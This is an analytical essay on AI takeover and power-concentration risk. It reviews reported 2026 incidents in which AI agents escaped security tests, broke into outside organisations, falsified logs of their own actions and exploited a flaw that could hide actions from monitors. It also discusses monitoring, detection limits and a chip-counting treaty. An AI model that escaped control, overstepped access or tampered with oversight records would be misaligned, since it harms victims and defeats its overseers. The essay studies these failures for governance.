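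Critics who debated the paper online doubted that drift alone could go so far. Loyal AI advisers would warn people, and, as with the production web, it is hard to believe that nobody would coordinate in time. The critics thought it more likely that power would end up with a few humans or with AI that was misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that keeping humans in the decision loop would not help much if the AI was misaligned. The objection is strong against the idea that people with loyal AI advisers would drift into extinction, but weaker against relative disempowerment. A comfortable population might never reach a point where resistance seemed worthwhile, and its advisers might correctly tell each person that resisting alone would do them more harm than good.

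The paper is also relevant to readers who fear a coup more than a gradual loss of human control. If the public's work and taxes no longer matter, people have little left to withhold from someone who seizes power suddenly.

### Restricting AI or spreading it

Remedies for terrorism and coups can conflict. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak places them on a scale from control to distribution. Governments can reduce the danger from terrorists by confining the most advanced models to trusted parties, limiting publication of AI research and discouraging models that anyone can download. These measures also help a small group gain exclusive access, which is one route to a coup. Spreading advanced AI widely can reduce that danger, but it also makes the technology available to people who want to make a virus. Barak thinks neither extreme would go well and prefers narrow restrictions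 aimed at measured dangers.

Barak says a pause in AI development could also concentrate power. He notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave a lasting advantage to the countries that had tested weapons before it, and a pause could do the same for today's leading AI companies. Very intrusive inspections could concentrate power among the inspectors. He still wants researchers to work on ways of verifying a pause, and was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes measures to spread power.

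A law could allow only a few vetted organisations to use the most capable model. The invented figures below give the chance of catastrophe under three policies, depending on whether the people who control access mean well or would seize power if they could. Each figure is the risk from misuse and accidents plus the risk of a coup.

| Policy | Controllers mean well | Controllers are hostile |
|---|---|---|
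| Wide access | 10% + 1% = 11% | 10% + 5% = 15% |
| Restricted access | 4% + 1% = 5% | 4% + 30% = 34% |
| Restricted access with outside checks | 4% + 1% = 5% | 4% + 15% = 19% |

The law cuts the risk by more than half if the controllers mean well, but more than doubles it if they are hostile. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore vote differently because they assume different things about the controllers. The law lowers the overall risk as long as the chance that the controllers are hostile is below 24%.

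Outside checks change the answer more than further argument about the controllers' character would. In the third row, the legislature, the courts and a rival supplier also have access to the model, and independent auditors test it for hidden loyalties. The law is then worth having unless the chance of hostile controllers is above 60%. But in practice the 4% for misuse and accidents would rise somewhat, because each additional organisation with access gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

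Barak's case for wider access relies partly on deterrence. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model for a secret operation. The officer may as well try if the worst he expects is a refusal, but he has much more to lose if the company might detect and expose the operation. Barak would have AI monitors look for such misuse, under strict limits on what they could report. Monitoring works only for models that run on the developer's computers, because nobody can monitor a downloaded copy. It would also do little to stop an executive who controlled the monitors.

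### How likely is hostile intent?

People do try to seize power by force. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. More than two-thirds took place in Africa and Latin America, and almost none in rich, long-established democracies, where most of the leading Western AI companies are based. South Korea is a partial exception, as a rich democracy whose president tried to seize power.

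This record could mislead in either direction. All those plotters needed human accomplices, and many other people probably gave up because they could not find enough. If AI makes a coup easier, people who would never have tried before may do so, like the employee in Carlsmith's example who steals only when she expects to succeed. On the other hand, democracies have long trusted generals with enough soldiers to attempt a coup, and very few have tried.

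The evidence about AI companies is mostly anecdotal. In a 2017 email later made public through a lawsuit, the OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and worried that the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control of AGI. The email shows that people in the industry took the danger seriously long before their systems were powerful, but it doesn't show that Musk or anyone else wanted to be a dictator.

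In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, found a line in its instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. This was a crude attempt to make an AI favour particular people, and it failed because users could get Grok to reveal its instructions. A loyalty hidden in its training would have been harder to find. Intent is also hard to judge from outside, since the public has only the company's account of who made the change and why.

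None of this evidence is precise enough to distinguish a 1% chance of hostile controllers from a 24% chance, and the right policy may depend on the difference. Surveys won't help much, because people who plan to seize power have a strong reason to lie. Companies could provide better evidence by reporting every unauthorised attempt to change a model's instructions or training, including attempts by their executives, to a body that those executives do not appoint.

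## How companies and governments responded to AI incidents in 2026

Until 2026, arguments about whether a warning shot would make people act relied on comparisons with other dangers, such as ozone loss and COVID-19. In July of that year, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a computer security test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. OpenAI and its rivals then admitted to other escapes, so there is now a small record of how institutions respond when AI escapes their control. The episodes can be compared by who noticed, how long the people affected waited to be told, what the company or government did, whether anyone could have forced it to act, and whether the measure lasted.

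Three outside researchers concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack grew mainly out of the agents' attempts to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents do not seem to have sought lasting power, so we can learn more from the incidents about how institutions react to misaligned AI than about what a takeover attempt would look like.

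### Eight weeks before OpenAI understood

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first clear signs of the incident appeared in May. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team noticed this and also saw an agent exchanging messages that it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents taking a computer security test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alarm came on 5 July, after agents had taken control of a shared service in OpenAI's research network and overloaded it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its security tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

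OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th, according to Dubach's blog. Three days later it announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Neither company yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen login details that Hugging Face recognised. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, 56 days after the first clear sign.

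The victim stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's staff and tools had picked up trouble three times before the breach, so its main failure was in handling the warnings rather than noticing them. The leaders who responded to the July alarm did not know about the messages between agents that colleagues had seen in May, and they treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software. OpenAI concedes that it was poor at passing on early warnings. It behaved like a confused institution, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

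OpenAI already had AI monitors that might have helped. They read the written reasoning of other models, and the company used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible but flattering, because the company had by then improved its monitoring, partly by using what it learned from the attack.

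California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test questions that had no solution and agents that kept trying to solve them. Bonta has the better case about the general danger. Agents had already escaped in May, and in another post from July, OpenAI described a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have stopped. But alarms look clearer in hindsight, and to judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alarms that summer turned out to be harmless.

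METR's investigation can't establish why the warnings went unheeded. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May, and METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded. The public explanation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI stopped, and when it started again

OpenAI halted the security test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the same family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they stopped one more version that was still in use. OpenAI wanted to switch off its own models and controlled the computers they ran on, yet it needed nine days to find them all.

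On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run, while smaller training and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the large run started on 28 August.

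In August OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders can't tell from that phrase how much it gave up.

The attack served as a warning shot, but it was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI's next model, Astra, looked capable of dangerous hacking, and the company told reporters that it was tightening its standards as models improved, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

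One of OpenAI's new rules addresses the mistake of 27 June. When the most severe kind of alarm sounds, responders now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever set it off. Previously, somebody had to make the case for stopping. The new rule resembles the right of any sailor on a carrier's deck to halt flight operations, although OpenAI set the rule itself and can change it.

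OpenAI's August overhaul left serious holes in its defences. On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. This time it set teams of AI agents to look for flaws by attacking its defences. The agents found previously unknown ones that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It told the public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

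In late September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision is unusual in the 2026 record because OpenAI held back a product because of its own tests, before the product had harmed anyone outside the company. No regulator required the decision or could stop OpenAI from reversing it.

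OpenAI's treatment of its own staff suggests the opposite. By 9 October it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". It defended the decision after they accused it of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to speak up, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). As in Aschenbrenner's case, outsiders can't easily judge who was right. But warnings within OpenAI had already failed to reach its leaders in May, so the company needs employees who will speak up.

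### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's disclosures

On 18 June, an AI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until 10 September, so for twelve weeks the officials responsible for the portal could not check what the agent had seen or look for other intruders who might have used the same route. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

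Companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a new disclosure framework and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

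On 30 July, nine days after a similar admission by OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. The timing suggests but does not prove that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic halted security tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

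| Episode | First known event | Disclosure | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | Early sign on 26 May; breach from 11 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July | For OpenAI, 56 days from the early sign and 10 from the breach | Models shut down from 20 to 29 July; some training paused for two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Government told on 10 September | 84 days | Notice to the government |
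| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Some tests and training halted for several weeks |
| September escape (OpenAI) | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days | Training of the most capable models paused for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Internal tests | Press report on 28 September | No outside victim to tell | October release shelved |

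A few months before its summer pauses, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

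One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, and that a promise its leaders would break under pressure gives false comfort. But Anthropic removed the promise for close races, where it was most valuable. A company with a large lead can pause with little risk and hardly needs a rule to make it do so. In a close race, a company that pauses risks falling behind, so outsiders have the most reason to want a commitment made in advance. Anthropic showed in the summer that it was still willing to stop some work for a few weeks, but not that it would stop for long enough to fall behind.

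### What governments did

Governments started later than the companies, and most of what they did in 2026 left the companies free to decide.

| Step | Date | Days after OpenAI's admission | Can it force a company to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August | 12 | Yes, under a law adopted in 2024 |
| US and China announce an AI dialogue | 25 September | 66 | No |
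| White House accord | 29 September | 70 | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry becomes official knowledge | 30 September | 71 | Not unless it leads to enforcement |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 | Yes, if a court orders it |

The European Commission can now demand information from developers of general-purpose models, order them to reduce serious risks, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators had set the start date for these powers two years earlier, so they were not a response to the incidents of 2026. The EU's AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that did most to attack Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. European law is therefore stronger on products than on laboratory work, where the worst incidents of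 2026 happened.

In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier he had said that the country was not going to put the brakes on. Trump thus asked companies to police themselves and ruled out a government-imposed slowdown, which they would most need from him if competition made self-policing too expensive.

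An official at the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, so it is not evidence that the attack prompted the government to act. The agreement between the United States and China, reached after a summit, includes a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could matter in a crisis, when each side might mistake an escaped AI for a deliberate attack by the other, but the agreement does not limit AI development.

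California's lawsuit is the step most likely to bind a company. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued in November under the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance doctrine. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It seeks financial penalties and a court order to change the company's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had found. Congress was still debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

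### A promise that shrank

One voluntary commitment has already led to agreements that outsiders can compare with the original pledge. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord.

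Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would catch them. Their access will include unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

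This is still less than Altman offered. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the September pledge.

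Internal messages and conversations matter a lot in this case. An assessor who studied only models and monitors in June might have learned that agents were escaping. The assessor would have had to talk to both teams to learn that one knew this and the other did not.

### The case that institutions noticed and paid to stop

After 20 July, OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the evidence, whereas the developer in most takeover stories explains it away and carries on. OpenAI told the victim and the public within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack. It shut down the models responsible, stopped valuable training twice and gave up a product release. Anthropic searched its own records and also stopped work.

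Responding to the incidents slowed the companies during an intense race. OpenAI's pauses in August and September totaled about 25 days, or about 40% of OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027*, although other research continued. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot, even though both it and its rivals had strong reasons to call it a technical fault in a test, since the attack had caused limited damage.

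OpenAI also let staff from METR and Redwood Research spend six days on its premises and gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR called this access an excellent precedent. OpenAI then published its own report, which includes the embarrassing fact that staff had let the test continue in June.

Institutions also seem to have learned. In the summer, OpenAI took eight weeks to publicly admit a problem after the first clear sign of it, compared with at most five days in September. By November there was an outside assessment programme, a new channel between two rival powers and a state lawsuit. Governments rarely move that fast on a new technology. If people respond this way to an incident without casualties, they would probably do far more after one that killed people. The events also fit Schubert's conditions for avoiding sleepwalking, at least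 when it comes to seeing the danger.

### The case that they acted late, voluntarily and reversibly

The same dates support a much harsher judgement, that OpenAI had what it needed to prevent the attack but let the tests continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's own account that it had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Another company had to stop OpenAI's agents. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker defences, the attack might have lasted much longer.

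OpenAI also fell into the habit Karnofsky warned about, of assuming that each repair had solved the problem. It fixed the faults it found, then restarted systems that still tended to look for faults. It closed one route to the internet in July, and agents found another a day after the tests resumed. It strengthened its defences in August, and a model got out in September.

Each company that paused decided for itself when to resume. No outside body had to approve the restart on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported a flaw, found in a pilot review earlier in the year, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The pledge of employee-level access was narrowed in the autumn, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause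 in February. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by sending little more than public material and redacted messages.

The pauses of 2026 showed that a company can stop its own training in days. They did not test whether anyone else could stop that company, or whether one country could verify that another had stopped. An off switch would be needed most in those cases, and Barnett and Scher want governments to build one even before they have the political will to use it.

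The test was also easy. Many of the agents barely tried to hide their aims from the people who could read their reasoning, and the victim was a technology company that could reconstruct what they had done. Once the news broke, OpenAI faced public anger, and doing nothing would also have hurt the company.

On balance, the pessimistic reading is more relevant to takeover. The record is good evidence that leading companies will act within days when a breach is public and plainly their fault. But OpenAI responded poorly before the breach, when the signs were ambiguous and internal, and a misaligned AI that could plan ahead would try to leave only signs like those. The best evidence against this conclusion is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. However, it did so two months into a scandal, so we don't yet know whether it will stay as cautious once public attention moves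 on. The record also mostly covers two American companies that talk about safety more than many of their rivals do.

### Why detected incidents say little about undetected ones

California's figure of 80 incidents counts those that somebody found. If *D* is the number detected and *p* is the share of all incidents that people detect, then

total incidents = *D* / *p*

If 80 incidents are detected, the total could be 100, with people catching 80% of them, or 800, with people catching 10%. We can't tell which is right from the count alone. Reported incidents could rise because AI is behaving worse or because companies are looking harder, and they could fall because AI has become safer or better at hiding.

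The detected incidents are also unlikely to be typical, because conspicuous attacks are easier to detect. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had earlier caused a breakdown in OpenAI's own network. An AI that entered one system, copied a few files and left would be much harder to find.

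Some of the evidence was unreliable. Agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would read those records. METR found successful falsifications, all small-scale, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. That low figure is reassuring, but it covers only falsifications the investigators could recognise. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable, and they say their data missed a small part of the activity.

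OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the terms and suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigations after serious incidents, with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically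 and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones.

A method biologists use to count fish can also help estimate how many incidents people miss. Suppose two teams search the same records separately. The first finds 60 incidents, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's incidents, so its 50 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 75. If only 10 appeared on both lists, the estimate would rise to 300. But the method assumes that the teams miss different incidents. If both rely on the same logs, and an agent has altered them, both teams will miss the incident, and their lists will overlap too much, making the estimate too low.

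A company can also plant harmless imitations of an escape and count how many its monitors catch. If they catch 60 out of 60, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. OpenAI's exercise in September was partly a test of this kind. The company says its agents did not find a route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. This is useful evidence about agents of roughly the same ability, but much weaker evidence about a future model that is better at hiding.

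### What to look for in 2027

A year with few reported incidents would prove little, since it could mean either that safeguards worked or that failures stayed hidden. The delay between a company's first internal sign of an incident and its decision to act would be more informative. If independent investigators found that this delay had fallen from weeks to hours in most cases, including cases that were never made public, that would strongly support the hopeful reading. Another incident like the Medicare portal, in which the victim heard nothing for months, would be strong evidence against it.

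If the optimists are right, a company will sometimes hold back a model because of its own test results, even while a rival is catching up, and will let outsiders check its fixes before it resumes. If pauses become shorter as competition increases, or companies stop announcing them, the optimists will have mistaken a response to bad publicity for a lasting change.

The assessors' reports will provide an early test. Apollo's four months end in 2027, and readers will be able to see whether it publishes unfavourable findings, how much OpenAI removes, and whether the company then widens access or lets the programme lapse. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard. It recommends that the US government place its own auditors inside AI companies, as it places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also calls for a hotline staffed by experts, agreed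 triggers for emergency plans and regular drills. In one of its scenarios, worried employees at a leading laboratory do not know whom in government to call. It would be possible to check before another disaster whether such a hotline existed and whether anyone answered it.

Binding rules would be the clearest sign that the response will last. Congress could pass the audit bill, a court could order OpenAI to change its testing, or the European Commission could use its new powers on a developer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. With state measures such as this and Illinois's SB 315, legislators will find out whether they can keep rules in place while the Justice Department is under orders to challenge state AI laws. Any of these developments would also help test Barnett's forecast of sensible federal or state rules. If by the end of 2027 the suit has ended in a payment without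 changes, the audit bill has died and the accord has no penalties, the warning shot will mainly have produced promises that the companies can withdraw.

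## How the risk estimate and the best plan change with the assumption

Whether those promises hold will affect the risk of takeover, but most published estimates can't show by how much, because they combine the technology and the human response in one percentage. In an early attempt to break down such a percentage, Carlsmith's 2021 report divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

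| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks such as strategy or research | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth | 65% |
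| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%.

### Where human correction enters

Several of the premises depend on what people do. Companies decide what to build and release, which affects the second and fourth premises. The fifth depends most on correction, meaning whether people can stop AI from going further after it has done roughly a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that they fail.

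The other five probabilities multiply to 12.8%, so the total is 12.8% of the fifth premise's probability. Someone who trusts governments to contain the damage might lower that premise to 10%, for a total of about 1.3%. Someone who expects them to handle it badly might raise it to 80%, for a total of about 10%. Their estimates differ eightfold even though they agree on every other premise. They might also disagree about how strong the AI would be, since a stronger AI is harder to contain.

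Changing one premise while holding the rest fixed is too simple, because one event can affect several of them. A warning shot that made governments better at containing AI would also make companies more careful about what they released, and would probably bring more money into alignment research. The third and fourth premises would then become less likely along with the fifth.

Suppose society is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 40% and 15% in a careful society and 90% and 65% in a careless one. These invented figures average to Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, but the total risk is 1.2% in the careful society and 11.6% in the careless one, an average of 6.4% instead of 5.1%. The average is higher because the society more likely to release dangerous systems is also less likely to contain them.

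Carlsmith's method can allow for this, because each probability is conditional on the premises before it. But the forecaster has to remember that a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably the careless one. In this example, the fifth premise should get a probability of about 50%.

### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

An average also hides which response people should prepare for. Greenblatt's ranking by political will separates the possibilities into five plans.

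| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries together | About 10 years | Large investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Safety work, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Getting safety research out of the AI with limited computing power, and preparing a handover that might be safe |
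| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Trying to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so on his figures the human response can change the risk about tenfold.

An overall risk estimate also depends on how likely each plan is. In the next table, the 7% and 75% are Greenblatt's, and every other figure is invented to show the method. The pessimist and the optimist assign the same risk to each plan and differ only in how they expect people to respond.

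| Plan | Takeover risk | Likelihood, according to a pessimist | Likelihood, according to an optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 8% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| E | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| **Total risk** | | **49%** | **31%** |

The pessimist could lower the total risk by making one of the plans safer or by making a better plan more likely. Halving the risk under Plan D would lower the total by about 11 percentage points, because the pessimist expects to end up with Plan D. Halving the risk under Plan A would lower the total by less than a tenth of a point. Moving 10 percentage points of likelihood from Plan D to Plan B would lower it by 3.5 points.

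Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. Another argument for this focus is that a monitoring technique a small team could run would still help if governments later secured ten years, whereas a treaty design wouldn't help a company that has three months. But better techniques could weaken the case for a treaty if companies used them to argue that the problem was under control.

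The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and the companies chose them, so the record so far looks more like Plan C or D than Plan A or B.

### A treaty that doesn't depend on trust

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, works out in detail an international agreement in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* is also called Plan A, because the project recommends it but doesn't predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the researchers' view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. MIRI, by contrast, wants a halt that could last for generations.

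Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains its rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The authors think China might plausibly agree, because its leaders also worry about social disruption and loss of control, and an enforced tie would suit them since they are behind in the race.

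Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to be worthwhile even for a government that expects its rival to cheat. It relies on counting the specialised chips that train advanced AI:

1. **New chips.** Only a few companies can design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these firms to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to check.
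2. **Existing chips.** Most are in enormous datacentres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through sales records. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5%.
3. **Inspection.** Both countries move their chips to licensed sites that the other side may audit. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take one to two years to develop.

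The missing 1.5% is still a lot of computing power. According to an estimate quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The middle estimate equals about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, needed about 200,000 chips for the night that led to disaster.

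Real chip smuggling gives some idea of how hard the count would be. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests one Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian datacentres than it imported. Investigators can learn from sales records that chips are missing, but they still have to find them. Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of the smuggled total, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and the other from evidence of their resale in China. Inspectors could use a similar cross-check.

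A cheating government would struggle to train a leading model without specialised chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could use in secret.

### The ceiling, and why it keeps rising

The agreement also limits how capable AI may become, and both countries raise this limit at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them, but only inside the monitored sites. In the mid-2030s the limit stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and a vast number of AI systems at that level work on alignment.

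Alexander does not assume the systems are trustworthy. The main protection is that they can't get out. AI from other companies and countries monitors them and refers anything suspicious to people. Guards search staff for storage devices. The sites' outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

For example, a 10-terabyte model would take about 25 years to copy out over a connection limited to 100,000 bits a second. But that connection could carry only about 2,000 words of text a second, and in the scenario everyone in the world is promised these systems. The sites would therefore need either faster connections or a reliable way to tell answers from stolen pieces of a model.

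This would hardly feel like a slowdown by ordinary standards. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

Alexander gives several reasons for not delaying much longer, the biggest being that agreements collapse. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before America left it. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips might also catch up eventually, although the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade. Better chips and methods might one day let a university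 laboratory train a dangerous AI, and then counting chips would no longer work. Alexander adds a reason missing from the main scenario, which is that a longer delay prolongs humanity's exposure to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help to prevent.

Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents still make policy, but the AI would refuse to help one of them stage a coup. This protects against hostile leaders only if people are right that the AI is aligned, because they could no longer overrule it if it turned out to be misaligned.

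### What is feasible and what is likely

Plan A makes a good case that two hostile governments could check each other's AI work without taking each other's word, because chip production is concentrated and large datacentres are visible. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to verify AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Inspectors may therefore be able to monitor a datacentre without knowing what an army's drones have been programmed to do.

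The scenario gives much less reason to expect that anyone will adopt the plan. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader asked how the American government was supposed to change. Someone replied that the plan depends on the government changing course and so "probably won't happen", but still favoured proposing it to the Trump administration and its successors.
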